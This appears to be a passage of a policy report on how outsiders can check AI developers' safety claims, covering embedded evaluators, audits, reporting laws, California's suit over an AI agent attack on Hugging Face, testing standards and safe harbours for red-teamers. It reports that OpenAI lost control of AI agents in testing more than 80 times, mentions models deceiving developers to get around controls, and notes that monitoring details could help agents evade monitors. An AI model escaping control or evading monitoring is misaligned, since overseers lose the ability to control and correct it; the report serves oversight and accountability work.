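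The terms OpenAI agreed to in November are better on this point because Apollo and Transluce can say when redactions affect their conclusions. Access and publication rights help less if evaluators don't have enough time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

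### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important findings so far came out in November 2026, when METR published two reports on Anthropic. For one, METR interviewed employees and studied internal data that Anthropic provided from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed much of the speedup came from AI's help with the research.

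METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders could have criticised the public report's argument, but they couldn't have reached this conclusion without the private evidence.

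The estimate could be right even if Anthropic was also right to say, in its summary for Opus 5.5, that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research for a sustained period. METR measured the overall pace of improvement, which also depends on factors such as staff and computing power. If those factors alone had made progress 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.5 (2/1.3), short of a doubling. If they had contributed nothing, AI would account for the whole factor of two.

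Readers can't work out the real split because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to "check METR's work". He said the causes of the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other companies go faster. The second reason is a safety concern if faster AI research is dangerous, but it also lets Anthropic keep the best evidence about its pace private.

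McCandlish said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI had sped up the research. He also said this work was separate from the embedded programme. The reports therefore show what METR can learn from internal data and interviews, but not whether Anthropic will honour its October terms. OpenAI's four agreements are even newer. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo didn't say when it would start.

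### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which is reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni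 said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

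Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Both sides may be describing the same conversations with METR, which Korbak saw as part of his job and OpenAI as a breach of its rules. A clear written rule about what employees can tell evaluators would make such disputes easier to judge.

The three warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up. If employees believe that talking to METR can cost them their jobs, evaluators may learn less from interviews, even if OpenAI is right about these cases. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four organisations in the November programme.

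### Can an evaluator depend on the company it evaluates?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR also uses these for research and engineering, so it benefits somewhat from good relations with the companies. It also depends on their goodwill because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

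Accenture's position is more awkward because it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust AI products. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting company to test its models and their safeguards through Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. A harsh report on a leading developer could hurt Accenture's AI adoption business as well as its relationship with Anthropic.

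Accenture's experience with business customers could also help it find problems that a research nonprofit would miss. Anthropic has been open about the problem with paying its own evaluator. Its announcement describes pooled or government funding as better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Other industries also let companies pay their auditors, so payment alone doesn't make the results worthless. But Anthropic also chose the evaluator, and it says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Readers have less reason to trust a favourable report from Accenture than one from METR under the terms of Anthropic's third tier.

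### From invitations to audits

In January 2026, before either company announced its programme, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more systematic arrangement, the frontier AI audit. They define it as an audit in which an independent auditor with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers systems no more than about a year behind the best.

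Brundage and colleagues' proposal is broader than any of OpenAI's four agreements. They want auditors to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Audits would cover the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones the company picked.

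The proposal's four levels of audit differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 relies on tests of a particular system and on information from the company, while level 2 adds internal records and interviews to judge the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception that would materially change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic came close to level 2 on one question, the pace of research, because it used internal data and interviews. Transluce's pilot looks more like level 1, because it covers only a few models and selected tests. Neither could rule out deception by a company that controls which records its evaluators see.

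To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would then have to trust the summary, and the problems with AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation are a reason for caution.

Auditors would also state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when one of them changed. A conclusion about Opus 4.6, for example, might lapse when Anthropic released a stronger model. Between full audits, automated checks would look for changes in the models and the software around them.

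To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms, which would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They recommend that a body like the one that supervises company auditors in the United States oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. OpenAI's November programme includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but not standard terms.

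The proposal has its own conflict of interest. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence if companies adopt it. According to the paper, contributing doesn't imply endorsing every claim. The argument about access doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the organisations that would carry out audits shouldn't be the only ones deciding what counts as a good audit.

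Brundage and colleagues designed the scheme for closed models, and much of it assumes that the company still controls its model. That company can fix a safeguard after a bad audit, report changes to the software around the model, and let auditors monitor the service. An auditor could certify the filters on Moonshot's own API, but the certificate wouldn't apply to copies of Kimi K3 that other people run.

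Other parts of an audit would work just as well for an open-weight developer. If Moonshot agreed, auditors could inspect its training data, pre-release test results and reasons for releasing the weights. For now, METR's published list of assessments labels its work on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership" and its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement".

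## What must developers report by law, and does the law reach both kinds?

Companies can stop inviting evaluators, but by December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states required AI developers by law to report on their models. These laws differ in whom they cover, what companies must report and who may read the reports. They also differ in whether they apply to a foreign developer whose only activity in a country is letting people there download its weights.

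Whether Western laws on the most advanced models cover a given model depends mostly on how much computing power went into training it, not on whether its weights are public. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American one is 10^26. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. At V3's efficiency and assumed rental price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million.

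### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that places such a model on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. The preamble lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, so posting weights for download counts as doing so.

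Article 53 gives these developers four duties:

1. keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and the results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request;
2. give documentation to companies that build products on the model;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training data.

Only the summary has to be public. A developer of an open-source model can skip the first two duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The reasoning is that users can already see much of what the documentation would contain. But the developer can qualify without publishing its test results, so it can release a model without giving any safety results to the public or the AI Office.

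Some open-weight models don't qualify as open-source under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, which exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users.

The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold if it decides the model poses such a risk.

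Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, which requires them to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), this report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop other models. The paper adds that companies must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. The public gets at most a summary of these reports.

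The Commission's August 2025 list of the code's signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. Companies that don't sign still have all the duties in the Act, but must show in some other way that they comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun by sending requests for information. It can fine a company for a misleading answer, which gives these answers more weight than a voluntary report. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or money in Europe, and withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't remove the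 copies people already have. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. When these developers release a new model, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions.

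Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to report much more. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far they used outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

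New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law, including the requirement for confidential quarterly summaries of internal use, but differs in giving companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue threshold and requires annual audits from 2028. California passed two more laws in 2026 on the people who check AI developers. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

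SB 53 can apply to companies based outside California. It also counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available for copying or modification, which describes an open-weight release. Many Chinese developers fall outside the law because they don't meet its threshold for computing power.

AB 2013, an older and less prominent California law, has a wider reach. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, and it covers free models that Californians can use. As worded, it applies to DeepSeek as well as Anthropic. However, the summary wouldn't let anyone search the data for benchmark questions.

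### China

China's main rules for generative AI date from August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can also require the provider to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works.

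A 2024 Chinese technical document sets out what companies should test. They need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The government receives the results, while the public sees little more than a list of approved services. Chinese officials may therefore already have refusal rates for DeepSeek's chatbot that an American researcher would have to measure by running the model's weights.

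These rules regulate services, so posting weights doesn't by itself bring a foreign developer under them. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights would have to file. Its filing may still lack tests for severe risks, since the rules focus on political content and social stability.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

Congress hasn't passed a comparable national law. The leading proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The duties would increase with the company's size.

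| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a risk framework, have an annual audit and report on internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

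The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and talk to staff, but the company could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, but the company could pay for the audit if the payment didn't depend on the result. The company would have to publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

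At least every six months, the licensed organisations would judge whether a company's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough that the benefits of its models outweigh the remaining risk. They would send their report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back an unfavourable one. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the company had failed to act.

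The bill clearly covers open-weight releases. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that first sold access to a model and later posted the weights might have to publish a new report. But the company could publish that report with the weights, when a warning would come too late.

The bill also has a gap that could affect smaller open-weight developers. Every frontier developer would have to report the risk assessments it made under its framework, but only large ones would need a framework. A company that trained a model above the threshold while spending less than $1 billion over three years might have no assessments to report.

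According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. A suspension, like a withdrawal ordered by the Commission, would work better against closed models than against weights that people had already downloaded.

As introduced, the bill would block new state rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

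The bill's prospects were unclear in December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him because he hasn't agreed to her changes. These include disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce hers in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

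On 29 September 2026, the largest American AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It isn't legally enforceable, and no Chinese developer signed it. It has had some effect, or at least given companies something to cite, as OpenAI did when it announced its embedded evaluators.

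### One new model each from DeepSeek and Anthropic

Suppose DeepSeek releases the weights of a new model under an open-source licence and also offers it through its app. The model uses 50 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but about an eighth of the American one. Suppose also that Anthropic releases a closed Claude model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic doesn't disclose the real figure for its models.

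| Law or bill | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, risk work, serious incidents, data summary | The same | The AI Office; the public sees the data summary |
| California AB 2013 | Training data summary | The same | The public |
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Framework, risk results, critical incidents, internal use | The public sees the framework and results; the state sees the rest |
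| New York RAISE, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as under SB 53 | The public and the state, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably nothing | Annual audit from 2028, among other duties | Depends on the document |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and algorithm filing for the app | Nothing, unless it offers Claude to the public in China | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Nothing | All three levels of duties | The public sees redacted reports; the government sees more |

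If DeepSeek had trained the model on 20 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the training compute would have been 6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, and the EU's open-source exemption would normally have applied. DeepSeek would then have needed only a copyright policy and a data summary, and the AI Office couldn't have relied on Article 53 to demand its test results.

The two companies would have to report different amounts of information mainly because of computing power. DeepSeek would still have had nothing to report under SB 53 if it had kept its weights private, and Anthropic would have had to report at least as much as before if it had released its weights. In practice, the American laws still leave out many open-weight models, because Chinese developers in particular have learned to build capable models with less computing power. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5,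 but a threshold based on computing power doesn't measure capability.

The FRONTIER Act might make this problem worse over time because it would let officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. A lower threshold would reach more foreign developers, but it would also burden more small ones.

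### What should companies report about models they use themselves?

SB 53, RAISE and the EU code all require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that none of them specifies exactly what to include. Their April 2026 proposal to fill this gap covers models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as conducting AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems that run them. A model counts even if customers can also use it, because it may have access inside the company that no customer would give it.

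Charnock and colleagues suggest questions about four subjects: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use. For example, companies would disclose how long models usually work without human direction, roughly how many employees can use them, and what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal models. If a company can't answer everything, it should start with four questions:

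- What worrying behaviour does it monitor for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because the answer is a number that an evaluator could compare with the company's logs. It should be easier to establish whether a person reviewed a particular change than whether Claude "led" a piece of research. But a company could count a quick glance as a review, so the question also covers the method.

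The proposal would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to putting the information in system cards, because a company may use a model for months without releasing anything. The public would get a general report, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the details.

The same questions are relevant to open-weight developers. For example, outsiders can't tell from testing the released weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro whether Moonshot uses the stronger full version or how it controls that version. But the proposal is designed to supply details for existing reporting laws, which don't cover every open-weight developer.

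### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also tried to hold a developer responsible under general law. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

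According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

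The suit has already made new information public. The complaint states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October.

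SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the death-or-injury condition, so developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model to the government within 72 hours.

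OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson says the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Bonta alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's violations remains unknown because of its "lack of transparency". No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

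Prosecuting companies for misleading statements could have the unwelcome effect of favoring developers that say little about safety. A company that publishes long safety documents gives prosecutors more statements to check against its conduct than a developer that releases weights with almost no safety claims. Mandatory reporting would reduce this advantage, at least for the companies it covers.

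### Burden, trade secrets and paper compliance

Technology companies object that different laws in different states will be expensive to follow. An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging what a safety report would cost Anthropic.

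A better argument is that the rules conflict. A company with one serious incident may have 15 days to report it in California, 72 hours in New York and as little as two days in the EU, and each law defines an incident differently. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, argues that such differences burden small businesses most. That is less of a problem for laws on frontier models, which mostly exempt small businesses. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors says that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

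Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to resolve the differences by matching the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, wants states to keep more freedom to experiment. He criticised a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal reporting to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who will report on them. Later reports could reuse test results and the confidential summaries that California and New York already require. That sounds plausible, but they didn't estimate the cost in money or staff time.

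Companies also worry about trade secrets and security. Competitors could infer from a sudden increase in the computing power used for internal research that a new model was on the way, and might speed up too. Details of a monitoring system could help people, or the AI agents it monitors, avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries of such information and giving regulators the rest.

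SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act allow companies to redact sensitive passages. Under the federal bill, a company would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for at least five years and send the government an unredacted copy. Officials could then check whether a company had used trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. The public would still have to trust the officials, but that is better than trusting only the company.

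The most serious objection to reporting laws is that companies may produce the required documents without becoming safer. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but lets them decide most of what they promise in them. It is hard to show that a company has broken a vague commitment. A company can also weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mandatory reporting could discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to disclose.

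Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report on internal use, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That may be too optimistic, because the record deters misleading statements only if someone is likely to get evidence that contradicts it. METR needed internal data to discover that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating.

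The audits in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by letting someone other than the company examine that evidence. A compliance audit can show whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate. The federal bill would require an assessment of adequacy for the largest developers. Illinois' audits begin in 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, the first audits of large developers would be due about a year later, and the adequacy assessments would have to wait until the government had licensed someone to do them.

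## What else would make claims easier to check, and at what cost?

Researchers and governments have proposed ways for outsiders to check claims without waiting for audits that begin in 2028 or for an invitation from a company. These include a common format for test results, legal protection for independent testers, fully open models, technical proof of which model a tester used, and testing across borders. Buyers and regulators would especially want help checking claims that an open-weight model is as good as a closed rival and claims that a closed model's safeguards hold.

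### A common format for test results

Published scores rarely come with the information needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and looked for a few basic settings, such as the limit on how much text the model could produce and the temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule.

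In 180 cases, developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Part of that gap may arise because the project's databases could miss settings that a developer mentions deep in a long document.

Scores often differ between organisations. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of comparable results from more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They didn't adjust for chance, so some of these differences may be noise.

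Differences in token budget can easily produce gaps of that size. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
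| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Even so, a reader who doesn't know the budget can't tell whether a ten-point lead on that test reflects a better model or a larger budget.

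The number of attempts also affects scores, especially when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it.

McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve instead of a single score. For most tests, the curve would show the share of runs that succeeded within a given number of tokens. A buyer could then look up the success rate at the budget it can afford. Newer models in the study generally did better at large budgets, so a small-budget test could understate how far an older or weaker model trails the best ones. The study included no open-weight models, which may respond differently to larger budgets.

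Several groups have drafted rules for reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including the prompts, tools, harness and limits on resources. CAISI has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmarks in general, on which it invited comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. (NIST, the US standards agency, houses CAISI.)

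Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. Average accuracy can hide differences in reliability. One model may always solve the same four tasks out of five, while another solves each task four times out of five. Both score 80%, but a business can plan around the first model's failures more easily because they always occur on the same task.

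Standardisation can go too far, because different users need different tests. A later NIST draft helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". A reporting standard can leave the choice of test open and fix only what evaluators disclose. Similar guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators grade every model's answers in the same way, but says they may prompt each model differently if they want to see its best performance.

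A good standard would also have evaluators register their tests before they see any results. Otherwise, a developer can run thirty tests and publish only the ten that make its model look best. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though this may be partly due to how they collected their data. A dated public plan would have let readers confirm CAISI's statement that it chose its tests of V4 Pro in advance.

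These rules would help most with comparisons between open-weight and closed models, because readers could see whether both had the same budget and number of attempts. They would help less with safeguards. The government network's guidance doesn't cover safeguard testing, and even a complete report of 500 failed attacks is weak evidence that a safeguard works if the attackers were unskilled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

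### Protection for independent testers

Anyone who wants to test a closed model's safeguards has to try to get around them, and companies' rules generally forbid that. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that researchers are not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who do so risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" for this work.

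The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes two voluntary commitments that companies would make to researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The legal commitment is not to take legal action against them, and the technical one is not to close their accounts. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* calls these an inadequate substitute because they are underfunded, represent too few communities and lack independence from the companies' interests.

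Since January 2026, HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive reports of security flaws from outsiders, has offered its customers a standard safe-harbour policy for AI testing. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts the policy agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

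The policy covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital adopted it for a chatbot built on Claude, a researcher might still need Anthropic's permission to attack the underlying model. Under the text published by HackerOne, copying an AI system to create a competing product may not count as good-faith research.

Because criminals could claim to be researchers, Brundage and colleagues oppose blanket immunity and would protect only people who can show that they followed published rules. Whether someone followed the rules could be judged afterwards, which is fairer to companies but leaves researchers less sure that they are protected while they work. Developers could offer these protections by contract now, along with a promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

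Safe harbours would do more than any other proposal here to help outsiders check safeguards, because many more people could attack a closed model and publish what worked. Most researchers need only an ordinary account to compare models' abilities, though tests of hacking or biology can look like abuse and trigger a ban.

A safe harbour would protect testers but wouldn't guarantee them access. When SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test because Claude Opus 4.7 kept refusing, a safe harbour would have protected SaferAI's account but wouldn't have switched off the refusals. Guaranteed access would have to include a fixed version of the model, affordable use and, for some work, a version without filters. Companies would reasonably want to vet people before giving them this access. If they also decided who passed, they would again be choosing their own testers, so an independent body would be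 a better judge.

### Fully open models

Stanford computer scientist James Landay, who calls open-weight releases "open distribution", wants universities to build leading models and release far more than the weights. He argues that universities can plan beyond the next product and publish work for others to check. Stanford HAI has adopted the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework as its standard. That tier requires developers to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or a thorough account of it that others can audit.

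He doesn't estimate the cost, but leading models are so expensive to train that universities would almost certainly need public money. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a more general reason for governments to pay in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect people's capacity to check AI systems' work to become scarcer than the work itself, and want governments to treat the means of checking as a public good. Fully open models fit that description because everyone can use what researchers learn from them and no single company has much reason to fund them.

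If a university claimed that its fully open model equalled a closed rival, outsiders could search the training data for benchmark questions, which they can't do with Kimi K3. The model would also help researchers improve their methods. For example, a team could train two small versions, one with benchmark questions added to the data and one without, and measure how much the added questions raised the score. The team could then check whether a method for detecting contamination without seeing the training data can tell the two versions apart before relying on that method for K3.

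None of this would show directly whether Moonshot's or Anthropic's claims are true. It would help least with checking safeguards on closed models, because much of the protection around Claude is part of Anthropic's service and doesn't exist in a university's model.

### Proving which model answered

A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights in the model's technical report or system card. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Anyone who later received the weights could compute their hash and confirm that it matched the published one.

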